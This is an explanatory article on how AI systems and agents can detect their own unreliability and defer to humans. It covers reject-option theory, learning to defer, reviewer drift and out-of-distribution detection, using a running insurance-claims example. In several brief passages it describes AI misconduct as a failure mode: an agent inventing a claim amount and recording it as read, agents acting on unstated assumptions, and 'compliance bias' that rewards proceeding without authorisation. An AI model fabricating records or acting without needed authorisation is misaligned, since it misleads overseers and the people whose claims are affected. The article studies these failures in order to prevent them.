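# When an AI system should flag its own degradation and ask for human help

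## What it means for an AI system to flag its own failure

An AI system flags its own failure when it signals that its output, or its present state, may be unreliable. The flag can be a low confidence score beside an answer, a question to a supervisor, or a halt with an explanation. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to work from 1970 on programs that may withhold a prediction. It has become more important with *agents*, systems built on large language models that carry out tasks in many steps, using software tools such as email, databases and payment systems. An agent's mistake can change a record or move money before anyone has a chance to catch it, as a reader might catch a chatbot's wrong answer on the screen.

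Suppose an insurer uses an agent to process motor claims. For each claim, the agent reads a scanned form, copies the policy number, accident date and repair cost into a database, and approves payment if the cost is below a limit. Then a garage sends a form with a new layout, which replaces the single total with two amounts under abbreviated headings the agent has never seen. The agent can guess that the larger amount is the cost and approve it, but the guess will look the same as a correct reading until somebody checks the payment. It can decline, leaving the claim unpaid with a note that it could not identify the cost. It can ask a claims handler which amount is correct, and wait. Or it can stop processing claims altogether, since other garages may have changed their forms too and it may already have misread some of them.

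*Abstention* is declining to give an answer or take an action. In *deferral*, the system passes a particular case to a human, who decides it. A *help request* is a flag sent to a person with a question or a handover, and the system waits or acts on it. The agent that asks about the two amounts makes a help request, and it can finish the claim itself once it has the answer.

Papers define abstention differently. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines it as refusing to answer a query, and includes refusals on ethical grounds, which carry no information about whether the system is working properly. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires an agent to end with an explicit refusal or question, without having carried out the consequential action that the task called for. An agent that halts silently does not meet this definition, and neither does one that pays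 a claim and adds that the amount was uncertain.

Many flags rest on a confidence score, which is useful only if it reflects how likely the system is to be right. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a part of reliability separate from how often the system succeeds. An agent has good *calibration* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration alone is not enough for deciding when to ask for help. An agent that is right on 80% of claims and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its score can't show which claims need a second look. The score also needs *discrimination*, the ability to separate likely successes from likely failures.

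### Five causes of unreliability

Some cases are hard even though the system has seen thousands like them. On a form in the old layout, a smudged handwritten digit may be a 1 or a 7. Hendrickx and colleagues use the term *ambiguity rejection* for withholding a prediction in such cases. They explain that more training data may not help, because the input may lack the information needed to decide, or the true pattern may be too complex for the chosen type of model to represent. A human reader may do no better with the same digit unless they can telephone the garage to check.

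The new layout is a different kind of problem. It is an *out-of-distribution input*, a single input unlike those the developers used to build the system. Withholding a prediction on such an input is called *novelty rejection*. No training set covers every situation, and a broken sensor or scanner can also make an ordinary case look strange. The model then has to extrapolate, and its confidence won't necessarily fall when it does. The new form may be easy for a claims handler, so deferral can help more here than with the smudged digit.

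Information may also be missing or contradictory. The form may lack a policy number, or give an accident date later than the repair date. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from programming and database work: a request to count "quick pit stops" with no duration given for "quick", or two sources that disagree on whether administrators have a special privilege. Greater skill at the task does not fill such a gap, because the answer may exist only in somebody's head. An agent can see some gaps in the instructions but finds others only after it starts exploring files and records.

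What an agent should do depends on the kind of gap it faces. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) recommends asking a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous, and looking up the answer or deferring when the agent doesn't know a fact. *Position* (2025), which argues for rethinking how language model agents express uncertainty, likewise says that an agent should ask about an underspecified request, and that a numerical score alone is a poor substitute. *AgentHabit* (2026) classifies agents' responses as asking and waiting, continuing while asking, continuing with stated assumptions, continuing with unstated assumptions, or omitting the affected part without explanation. The last two give the user no flag.

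*Drift* is a change in the data, or a loss of accuracy, that builds up over time. If repair prices rise month by month, an agent that checks invoices against last year's prices will challenge more and more honest claims, though no single invoice looks odd. Decline can also happen within one long session, partly because the chance of failure compounds with each step. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) starts from the observation that if each step succeeds independently with probability *r*, a task of *H* dependent steps succeeds with probability *r^H*. At 99% per step, a hundred-step task succeeds only about 37% of the time, although the agent is no worse at the end than at the beginning.

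The agent may also get worse as it works. *Agent Drift* (2026) proposes several mechanisms: old and irrelevant material fills the model's context window, inputs in a specialised job move away from the training data, and the model's earlier outputs return as inputs, so a small error sets a precedent. *ContextEcho* (2026) examines a related change in long programming sessions, where tool feedback accumulates, software condenses the earlier conversation, and the agent's behaviour may move away from how it began.

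Finally, the fault may lie in the system's own software or conduct. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a spring 2026 case in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Engineers had shipped a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions. A fault of conduct can occur without a bug. If the claims agent cannot open a form, invents a plausible amount and records it as read from the page, the record is false even if every component is working.

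These causes overlap. A new form from one garage may be an isolated oddity or the first sign that the whole trade is changing its paperwork.

### One case or the whole system

If an agent can't read the amount on a new claim form, a claims handler can look at the form and supply it. But if the agent has been misreading that layout since Monday, somebody has to pause payments and find and recheck the earlier claims, and the handler may have no authority to do any of this. A flag about the whole system therefore has to reach different people from a flag about one case, and those people have to reconsider work that already looks finished.

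Flags about individual cases can add up to evidence about the system. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) is a proposed set of rules for work that people and agents share. Software records each abstention under a category, such as insufficient evidence, and operators watch the rate. Too many abstentions may point to missing tools, unclear policies or badly set limits on what the agent may do alone. This works only if individual cases trigger flags, and a slow rise in repair prices may not trigger any.

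The system can detect the problem itself, or an outside monitor can, such as a separate program, an auditor who samples old cases, or the users. The designs that Hendrickx and colleagues describe show what can be detected from outside the model and from within it. A *separated* rejector is a filter that inspects the input before the model receives it. Engineers can add one to almost any existing model, but it can measure only how closely the input resembles the training data. A *dependent* rejector also uses the model's output, such as its confidence score, so it can catch cases that are familiar but hard, provided the score is reliable. An *integrated* rejector is part of the model, which learns when to withhold predictions as it learns to make them.

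Another advantage of self-detection is that the agent has access to the assumptions it made along the way. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, observe that an agent which proceeds despite uncertainty typically leaves no log of the assumption that filled the gap, so an outside monitor has little to examine. But the fault may also damage the agent's ability to notice it. In the Claude Code case, the agent was losing the record against which it might have checked its behaviour, and it was users who reported the forgetfulness and odd choices of tool. The US standards institute NIST calls monitoring after deployment a crucial practice because AI systems introduce variability and behave unpredictably. A second AI system is not automatically an independent monitor, however. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* warns that agents may share training histories, in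 which case their agreement may reflect a shared mistake.

Engineers appear to disagree about how a failing system should behave. Rabanser and colleagues take from aviation and car-making the principle that a robust system degrades gracefully when conditions worsen. Bainbridge (1983), writing about process plants where a human operator is expected to take over in abnormal conditions, distrusted graceful degradation in computers. An automatic controller can keep correcting for a growing fault until the trend is beyond control, and its smooth performance hides the fault from the operator. She concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously", a line reproduced in *Ironies of automation* (2020), a commentary on her paper. Both demands are reasonable if we separate how a system performs during a fault from whether it reports the fault. For example, a claims agent may go on handling the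 old forms while it sets the new ones aside, so long as it tells somebody at once that it is doing so.

### The two errors

An agent can err by staying silent when it needs help or by asking when it doesn't. Silence can lead to a wrong action and to later work that builds on it. Needless questions take up people's time and attention, and enough of them defeat the purpose of having an agent. In a post on building trustworthy agents, Anthropic describes this balance from the developer's side, explaining that an agent that stops at every possible question loses most of the autonomy that makes it useful, while one that never stops to ask risks misreading what the user intended.

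Reducing one of the two errors tends to increase the other because the agent usually decides whether to ask by comparing an imperfect score with a threshold. Suppose the agent would get 50 of 1,000 claims wrong. With a lenient threshold, it asks about 60 claims, including 30 it would have got wrong, so it asks 30 needless questions and lets 20 errors through. With a stricter threshold, it asks about 240 claims and catches 45 errors. Only 5 errors get through, but 195 of the questions are needless.

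Answering only the cases that pass such a threshold is called *selective prediction*. In this example, *coverage*, the share of cases the system handles itself, falls from 94% to 76%, and *selective risk*, the error rate on those cases, falls from about 2.1% to 0.7%. Where to set the threshold depends on how harmful an error is compared with the burden of asking a human, a tradeoff that decision theory can make precise.

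Moving the threshold is not the only remedy. Liu and colleagues borrow from signal detection theory, a method for separating an observer's ability to tell two things apart from their readiness to report one of them. It uses the *hit rate*, the share of cases needing a flag that get one, and the *false-alarm rate*, the share of other cases that get one anyway:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

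*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

Here *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. *d′* measures discrimination, and *c* measures where the threshold sits, with positive values meaning a lean towards acting. In the claims example, the hit rate rises from 60% to 90% and the false-alarm rate from about 3% to 21%, so *c* drops from 0.8 to −0.2 while *d′* stays at about 2.1. The agent has become more cautious but no better at telling which claims it will get wrong. Reducing misses and false alarms together requires a higher *d′*, which takes better information or a better score.

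Developers do not always choose the balance deliberately. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that scoring agents by completed tasks creates what they call *compliance bias*, an incentive to proceed without the necessary inputs, evidence or authorisation. A lucky guess then scores as well as a checked answer, and a pause may score nothing.

### Four links of a useful help request

A help request prevents harm only if the system notices the problem, acts on what it noticed, and reports it accurately, and a competent person answers in time. Even if each of these four steps succeeded nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole process would succeed only about two times in three.

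To notice its own failure, a system has to solve the detection problems described above, and the evidence may appear only midway through the work. Acting on that evidence is a separate step. Liu and colleagues give the example of a travel agent program told to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. If it cancels first and then finds no suitable seat, the traveller has no flight, however well the program describes the problem. The system has to flag the problem before the irreversible step and hold off on that step until the question is resolved.

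The report must then accurately describe what happened. An agent that never opened the garage's form but reports an illegible scan sends the handler to fix the wrong thing. The report must also be complete. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for messages from agents to people, requires each request to include its reason, its context, and the input the agent needs. "Unable to process claim" meets none of these requirements. A handler can answer in seconds if the agent instead writes, "The garage's new form shows two amounts, headed *net* and *clm*; which is the repair cost?" Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian also want a structured record of each pause, because a justified stop and a crash can look the same from the outside.

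The answer to a request for help depends on the person's knowledge, authority and free time. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) consider several agents that share one human, who is only occasionally available and can answer one question at a time. One programming agent may need to know which time zone defines a business day while another asks whether a customer may combine two discounts. Every question delays the others, so an agent should keep looking for the answer while it waits and withdraw the question if it finds it. Some settings allow a pause of hours, but others, such as remote assistance for driverless cars, may allow very little.

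Designers also have to decide what happens when nobody replies. CHAP lets an agent attach a default to a minor question and proceed on it after a set time, which is sensible for a reversible choice but dangerous for a payment. Even when someone does reply, the reply may not give them control. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists a separate failure in which someone recognises the problem and tries to stop the agent, override it or take over the task, but cannot.

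## What theory says about when to act, abstain or defer

In decision theory, the choice between acting and asking depends on which has the lower expected loss. C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that recognise printed characters, set out the basic rule in 1957. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), he solved the problem in two forms, one with a fixed penalty for each abstention and one with a limit on how often the system may abstain. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow derived a general relation between errors and abstentions under the best rule. Later researchers adapted the rule for situations where nobody can quantify the loss from an error, and for human reviewers who make mistakes.

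### Chow's reject rule

Suppose a wrong payment costs our insurer 100, a claims handler's review costs 5, and the handler gets 2% of reviewed claims wrong. If the agent has probability *p* of getting a claim wrong, the expected cost of acting alone is 100 × *p*. If it asks, the insurer pays 5 for the review and can expect to lose another 2 to the handler's mistakes, or 7 in total. So the agent should ask whenever *p* exceeds 7%.

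In general, let *L* be the cost of an error, *r* the cost of a review and *q* the probability that the reviewer is wrong. Acting costs *pL* and asking costs *r* + *qL*, so the system should hand over the case when

*p* > *r*/*L* + *q*

In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) write Chow's rule with a single fixed cost for rejecting a case, which is 7 in this example. The rule gives the lowest total cost because each claim adds to the total separately, so the system can choose the lower-cost option for each one. Being able to ask doesn't change which answer the system should give when it does act.

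The savings can be large if few cases are risky and the agent can pick them out. For example, an agent with a 2% chance of error on 900 claims and a 32% chance on another 100 would get 50 of the 1,000 wrong on average. If each error costs 100 and each review costs 7, acting on all the claims costs 5,000 and asking about all of them costs 7,000. Asking only about the 100 hard claims costs 700 for the reviews and 1,800 for errors on the other 900, a total of 2,500.

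Claims that are hard for the agent may also be hard for the handler. If the handler gets 10% of them wrong, asking costs 5 + 10 = 15, and the threshold rises from 7% to 15%. A claim that the agent has a 10% chance of getting wrong should go to the handler under the 7% threshold but stay with the agent under the 15% threshold.

The threshold also depends on the cost of an error. If a wrong payment costs 1,000, perhaps because the insurer can't recover the money, the threshold for deferring to the handler with the 2% error rate falls from 7% to 2.5%. If it costs only 10, the threshold rises to 52%. However costly errors become, the threshold never falls below the handler's error rate, because there is no point in paying to send a case to someone more likely to get it wrong.

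The same comparison can include abstention as a third option. Suppose that leaving a claim unpaid until next week costs 20 in complaints and penalties. If a handler is available at a total cost of 7, the agent should never abstain. If nobody is available, it should act when its chance of error is below 20% and abstain otherwise. Developers can train an agent to weigh these costs by penalising a wrong answer more heavily than an abstention.

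An agent deciding whether to ask for a review should count the delay, and should treat a review as more burdensome when reviewers have too much to do. It should also count the harm an error would do to later work that builds on it, so it should generally ask more readily at an early step on which many others depend.

The probability of error is harder to obtain. Chow assumed complete knowledge of the relevant probabilities, which is usually unavailable in real problems, as *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proves that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer. For example, if the agent underestimates its probability of error on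 repair costs but estimates it accurately on dates, a lower threshold for repair costs can partly compensate.

However, the estimates only need to fall on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates this with an example in which an error costs 1 and a rejection costs 0.2. A system choosing between two answers should then act if one of them has a probability above 0.8, whether the true figure is 0.88 or 0.96. Unfamiliar inputs are dangerous because a system's confidence on them can be far above the threshold when its accuracy is far below it.

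### Selective prediction and the risk-coverage curve

The harm from an error and the burden of asking for help are often hard to express in the same units. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of putting a value on the decision to disengage a car's autopilot. A designer can avoid the problem by setting a target for either the error rate, such as errors on at most 1% of the claims the agent handles itself, or the workload, such as at most 100 reviews a day.

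Any such target trades coverage, the share of cases the system handles itself, against selective risk, the error rate on those cases. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) set out to find the best achievable trade-offs in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold gives the *risk-coverage curve*. The claims agent that gets 50 of 1,000 claims wrong has a selective risk of 5% at full coverage. On the same curve, the lenient threshold described earlier gives 2.1% at 94% coverage, and the stricter one gives 0.7% at 76%. A better confidence score would lower the curve, leaving fewer errors at the same coverage.

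Franc and colleagues proved that the best rule has the same form whether a designer fixes the penalty for rejection, fixes the selective risk and maximizes coverage, or fixes the coverage and minimizes selective risk. The system gives its best answer when the expected loss is below a threshold and rejects the case when it is above, with a random choice sometimes necessary for cases exactly at the threshold. If handlers can review 100 claims a day and are equally good at all of them, they will prevent the most errors by reviewing the 100 that the agent is most likely to get wrong. The agent then only needs to rank its claims correctly by probability of error, whereas under Chow's rule, which uses a fixed penalty, it must identify which claims lie above a particular probability.

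A fixed target can still waste effort, because it implies a cutoff for the chance of error that nobody has checked against the costs. If the hundredth claim on the day's list has only a 3% chance of error, then at the costs above, the handlers are reviewing claims they should leave to the agent. If it has a 20% chance, the agent is probably keeping claims that the handlers should review.

El-Yaniv and Wiener studied whether a system can guarantee zero errors on the cases it accepts. They made the favourable assumption that some rule in the family available to the learner labels every case correctly. The system can then answer only when all the rules that fit its training data agree. If the family is finite, the share of cases it has to reject shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of training examples.

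With an infinite family this guarantee can fail completely. Linear classifiers separate two classes with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions, and even for them there are distributions of cases where any learner that ensures zero error must reject everything. An agent that must never make a mistake may therefore have to ask for help on every case. This is a worst case, and El-Yaniv and Wiener also proved that linear classifiers can achieve useful coverage when the data come from a mixture of bell-shaped clusters. But they warn that very low error targets may in general require very high rejection rates.

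Geifman and El-Yaniv accepted a small error rate and found a way to guarantee it for neural networks. They took a trained image classifier, a confidence score, and thousands of labelled images to set the threshold. Their algorithm sorts these images by confidence and searches for the lowest threshold that meets the target. At each threshold it tries, it counts the errors among the accepted images and calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be, given that count. The search tries only about log₂ *m* thresholds for *m* images, and the algorithm divides the permitted risk of a false guarantee among them. The result is a threshold for which

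Pr(selective risk > target) < *δ*

They set *δ* to 0.001, so the guarantee should fail for fewer than one in a thousand random draws of the labelled images. The table gives the coverage they achieved on separate test images. In the top-5 task, an answer counts as correct if the true label is among the network's five best guesses.

| Image task and network | Coverage at a 2% error target | Coverage at a 5% error target |
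|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 categories (VGG-16) | 84.7% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 categories (VGG-16) | 21.3% | 44.5% |
| ImageNet, best guess (ResNet-50) | 25.9% | 48.8% |
| ImageNet, top 5 (ResNet-50) | 59.4% | 88.5% |

These coverage figures come from mid-2010s networks and are out of date, but the method works with any classifier and any confidence score. Across the 38 combinations of task, network and target that Geifman and El-Yaniv reported, the error rate on the test images never exceeded the calculated bound. The choice of score affected coverage a great deal. On ImageNet at 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% when the score was the network's highest output, and more than 20% when the score was based on repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off.

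The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. An insurer that set its threshold on last year's forms has no guarantee for the new layout. The guarantee also applies only to the average, so the overall error rate can be 1% while the rate on forms from one small garage is 20%.

Certifying a low error rate also takes a lot of labelled data. By the formula Geifman and El-Yaniv use, with 5,000 labelled cases and their *δ*, certifying a 1% error rate takes about 940 accepted cases with no errors. Certifying 0.1% would take more than 9,000, so 5,000 labelled cases would not be enough. For rare and serious failures, a company may have too few checked examples to prove that its threshold is safe.

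### When the human and the machine fail on different cases

So far we have assumed that the reviewer's error rate is the same for every case, which is rarely true. Suppose the agent misreads 20% of smudged digits and 12% of forms in the new layout. The handler misreads 25% of the smudged digits but only 1% of the forms in the new layout. With an error cost of 100 and a review cost of 5, a smudged digit costs 20 if the agent acts and 30 if it asks. A form in the new layout costs 12 if the agent acts and 6 if it asks.

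The agent should therefore keep the claims on which it is less reliable and hand over the others. No threshold on its own error probability can achieve this, because any threshold low enough to hand over the claims with the new layout would also hand over the smudged ones. The agent's estimates in this example are already exact, so better calibration wouldn't help. The agent lacks an estimate of how well the handler would do.

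*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) uses a medical example to argue that the decision to defer should depend on the doctor's accuracy as well as the model's confidence. A model that detects melanoma may be very inaccurate on the unpigmented form of the disease, so a system that considers only the model's confidence would pass those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even less accurate on them, the model should make the prediction despite its uncertainty. For illnesses that the doctor knows well, the model should defer more often than its uncertainty alone would justify.

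They proposed *learning to defer*, in which developers train a model to minimise the losses of the human and the machine together:

total loss = sum over cases of [(1 − *s*) × model's loss + *s* × (human's loss + price of asking)]

Here *s* is 1 if the model passes the case to the human and 0 if it decides the case itself. If the human's loss is the same on every case, the last bracket is constant and the problem reduces to rejection with a fixed penalty. Madras and colleagues proved this equivalence, which makes Chow-style rejection learning a special case of their framework.

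The researchers tested the idea on two datasets, one for predicting whether criminal defendants would reoffend and the other for predicting patients' health risks. They simulated each human decision-maker with a second model, trained with information that the first one lacked. In one test, they made the simulated human inconsistent by reversing 30% of its decisions for one group (younger defendants in the first dataset and men in the second). This left the simulated human less accurate overall than the first model. Even so, the best combination of the two was more accurate than either alone, because the first model deferred more often on the group for which the simulated human was reliable.

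This is good evidence that a model can learn where another decision-maker is weak, but not of how large the gain would be with real people. In the criminal justice data, the simulated human's extra information was whether the defendant had gone on to reoffend violently. This gave it part of the answer in advance, which no judge has.

### Training a model with a "defer" option

The total loss above is hard to minimise directly when the losses are counts of mistakes. A count jumps when a decision changes and stays flat otherwise, so it gives a training algorithm no gradient to follow. Developers instead minimise a smooth substitute, called a *surrogate loss*, and hope that this also minimises the number of mistakes. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found a surrogate for which they proved this in the ideal case.

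When asking is free, the best possible rule is to defer on case *x* if the human is at least as likely to be right as the machine's best answer. Adding a penalty for asking gives Chow's inequality again, except that *q*, the human's probability of being right, now varies from case to case.

Their method adds "defer" to the model's list of possible answers as one more class. A classifier with ten labels then has eleven outputs, and a standard formula called the softmax converts their raw scores *g* into positive shares that sum to 1:

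*s*(*k*) = exp(*g*(*k*)) / sum of exp(*g*(*j*)) over all labels *j* and "defer"

For each training example, developers need the true label *y* and the human's answer *m*. The surrogate loss is

loss = −log *s*(*y*) − 1[*m* = *y*] × log *s*(defer)

1[*m* = *y*] equals 1 if the human was right and 0 otherwise. The first term, which is the usual loss for training a classifier, rewards a larger share for the true label. The second term rewards a larger share for "defer", but only on examples the human got right. The two terms compete because the shares sum to 1. In use, the system defers if the share for "defer" is at least as large as the share for every label.

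This works because, averaged over many cases that look the same to the model, the loss is a weighted sum of the negative logarithms of the shares. Each label's weight is its probability, and the weight for "defer" is the human's probability of being right. The sum is smallest when the shares are proportional to the weights. For example, if a smudged digit has a 70% chance of being a 1 and a 30% chance of being a 7, and the handler would read it correctly 90% of the time, the weights sum to 1.9. The best shares are then 0.37 for "1", 0.16 for "7" and 0.47 for "defer". The system correctly defers, since the handler has a 90% chance of being right and the best label, "1", has only a 70% chance.

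Mozannar and Sontag therefore call the loss *consistent*, meaning that the model that minimises it makes the same decisions as the best possible rule. The proof assumes that the true averages are available and that the model can represent any function. It doesn't show how many examples are enough or how a model of limited size will behave. Mozannar and Sontag acknowledge that consistency may not guarantee much if the model can't represent the best rule. The proof also covers only the human and the cases in the training data, not a new reviewer or a changed form.

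An alternative is to train the classifier by itself, train a second model to predict whether the human will be right, and compare the two. This is also consistent, but it can waste a limited model's capacity. In an example that Mozannar and Sontag constructed, the human is perfect on the larger of two groups and the classifier can draw only one straight line. A classifier trained alone draws a compromise line that doesn't properly separate the classes in either group. Joint training allows the classifier to fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the human.

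In 200 simulated trials of a similar problem, joint training was 6.4 percentage points more accurate on average. This gain appeared only when the researchers modified the loss so that the classifier ignored the label on examples that the human got right. In a test on CIFAR-10 images with only 2,000 training examples, the joint method reached 70.1% accuracy and the separate method 62.3%. The simulated human in that test recognised five of the ten categories perfectly and guessed at random on the rest.

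Another experiment used real crowdworkers' answers to simulate an average annotator, who was right on about 95.2% of images. The whole system was 96.3% accurate with joint training and 95.1% accurate with the separate method. But joint training sent 48% of the images to the human, compared with 21% for the separate method. At the claims example's prices of 100 for an error and 5 for a review, the joint system would cost about 613 per 100 images and the separate one about 594. The joint system would cost more despite its higher accuracy because the loss in this experiment included no penalty for asking the human. Mozannar and Sontag note that developers can easily add one.

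Accuracy also reveals little about who is affected by the remaining errors. In a test on classifying offensive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.23 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for the simulated human, but 0.45 when the separate method combined the two. Joint training did not significantly reduce it. A system can therefore be unfair even if its reviewer is fair, because the result depends on which cases reach the reviewer.

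### Deferral to clinicians

Medical screening offers a more realistic test because hospitals hold large numbers of past cases with both a clinician's opinion and a confirmed diagnosis. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues used such records to develop CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), described in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (*Nature Medicine*, 2023). CoDoC works alongside an existing diagnostic model without changing it. It learns from past cases which of the model's confidence scores indicate that the model is more reliable than clinicians, and which indicate that clinicians are more reliable.

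The main comparison was with breast cancer screening in the UK, where two readers examine each mammogram and an arbitration step settles disagreements. CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives (healthy women wrongly flagged) without missing more cancers, and it reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. The researchers also found improvements in tuberculosis screening.

These results are retrospective. Google DeepMind (2023), which developed CoDoC with Google Research, described the settings as hypothetical and the mammograms as a de-identified dataset. The clinicians had already read the images in their ordinary work, and the researchers calculated what would have happened if CoDoC had chosen whether to follow the AI or the clinician. In a live system, the clinicians would receive only the deferred cases and would know that a machine had selected them. They might then read more or less carefully,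 and their earlier readings can't show which.

No prospective trial of CoDoC appears to have followed. Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection of breast cancer*, studied a commercial AI system in live screening, but as an additional reader on top of the usual two. This design can bring extra cases to a clinician's attention, but the AI never decides a case alone, so the study doesn't show whether the savings in CoDoC's retrospective results would hold in practice.

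### When the reviewer tires, changes or is absent

Standard learning to defer assumes that human reviewers are as reliable in deployment as in the training data. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, collect evidence against this. In one study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. By Chow's inequality, each percentage point added to the reviewer's error rate raises the threshold for asking by one point. A fixed rule that is right in the early morning may therefore send reviewers far too many cases by late morning.

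Mou and colleagues assume that a human's chance of being right varies over time as well as from case to case. Their system uses a recurrent network, which carries a summary from one case to the next, and its inputs include whether the human's last checked answer was correct. They tested it on image sequences with simulated reviewers whose accuracy followed the records of three real annotators. Their system raised accuracy over a standard one that ignored time, from 90.4% to 93.7% for the annotator with the largest gain and from 93.9% to 94.8% for the one with the smallest.

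Mou and colleagues also replayed the annotators' actual answers, 200 from each, and found gains of similar size, though the smallest was too uncertain to count as an improvement. The system also did better than the standard one in a test on chest X-rays, but they had exaggerated the simulated radiologist's fatigue to make the differences between methods visible. We therefore can't estimate from this test how much a hospital would gain.

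Most of the improvement came from learning the usual pattern of the reviewer's day. When the researchers withheld all feedback on whether the reviewer was right, the system lost at most 0.36 percentage points on the image task. Feedback mattered more when the reviewer departed from the usual pattern. But the system receives feedback only on the cases it defers, so if it stops deferring to a tired reviewer, it can't tell when they have recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring extra cases to check.

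Adapting to a tired reviewer is risky for a system whose own performance may be getting worse. Mou and colleagues assume that the relation between cases and correct answers stays the same while the human changes. If the forms change on the same afternoon that the handler tires, the agent will take over more claims just as its own error rate rises. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that their method can reduce human oversight when the model is wrong, and they recommend that experts always be able to override it.

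A new reviewer poses a different problem because the system has no record of their strengths. In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) train a model to infer a person's pattern of errors from a small set of past decisions with known correct answers. In the hardest version of their ten-category image test, they had only 20 such decisions per reviewer for training. They report that performance quickly approached that of a system trained on complete records. However, their ten reviewers were simulated, and in the ten-category tasks each was always right on eight categories and always wrong on the other two. Real people's mistakes are less regular, so 20 examples would probably reveal less about them.

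Sometimes no reviewer is available. In the example of the handler who gets 2% of claims wrong, suppose that half of the agent's requests go unanswered, after which the agent acts on its own judgement. If the delay costs the same 5 either way, asking costs 5 + 1 + 50 × *p*, compared with 100 × *p* for acting at once, so the threshold rises from 7% to 12%. When reviewers are not reliably available, the agent therefore has a reason to ask less often, unless it can safely leave the task undone when no reply comes.

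*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that must learn while it works, as experts come and go and their reliability changes. After each case the system finds out only whether the option it chose was correct, so if it answers the case itself, it never learns what an expert would have said. The researchers measure *regret*, the extra loss the system accumulates compared with the best fixed rule of the same type chosen in hindsight. They prove that expected regret over *T* cases grows no faster than *T*^(2/3). The bound on average regret per case therefore shrinks towards zero, but halving it takes eight times as many cases.

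The proof assumes that the correct answers follow a fixed pattern given the information the system has, and that simple linear scores are enough to find the best decisions. It also requires the system to experiment. At the thousandth case, the system still has a 10% chance of choosing at random among all its options, including answers it thinks are wrong. This is tolerable for sorting news articles, the task in one of the experiments, but an insurer could hardly let an agent approve claims at random to learn when it should have asked for help. Sending random extra cases for human review would be safer, but the proof doesn't cover a system that experiments only in this way.

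## How unfamiliar inputs and gradual decline are detected

An agent must estimate its chance of error to tell whether it exceeds the threshold for asking for help, but on unfamiliar inputs the estimate is often far too low. One reason is that a standard classifier has no "none of these" option. Its softmax outputs always sum to 1, so a network trained only on cats and dogs must divide all its confidence between them, even when the picture shows an aeroplane. Because softmax is exponential, a modest gap between the two raw scores can produce near certainty. A gap of 2 gives the leading label 88%, a gap of 4 gives 98%, and a gap of 8 gives 99.97%.

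In one common type of network, this gap can grow without limit as the input moves away from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for ReLU networks, which divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and apply a linear formula within each one. If we multiply an input *x* by a larger and larger number *α*, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There the score for label *k* is

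*f*ₖ(*αx*) = *α*(*V*ₖ · *x*) + *a*ₖ

where *V*ₖ and *a*ₖ are fixed. In almost every direction, one label has a steeper slope than the others, so its lead grows in proportion to *α* and its share approaches 100%. Dividing every score by the same constant, a standard correction for overconfidence, doesn't prevent this.

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't directly apply to images, where pixel brightness has a maximum. Developers can also add an extra class to the network. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that this stops confidence in the ordinary labels from becoming arbitrarily high far from the training data. But the garage's new form in our insurance example resembles the old forms in most respects, so it isn't far away in this sense, and a system has to detect the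 few differences that matter.

### Scoring a single input

The simplest detector flags an input when the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold. Confidence here is the *maximum softmax probability*, the largest probability the classifier assigns to any class. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) found that this works better than the raw confidence figures suggest. The paper's digit classifier had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, but it was usually even more confident about real digits, so ranking inputs by confidence still helped separate the two.

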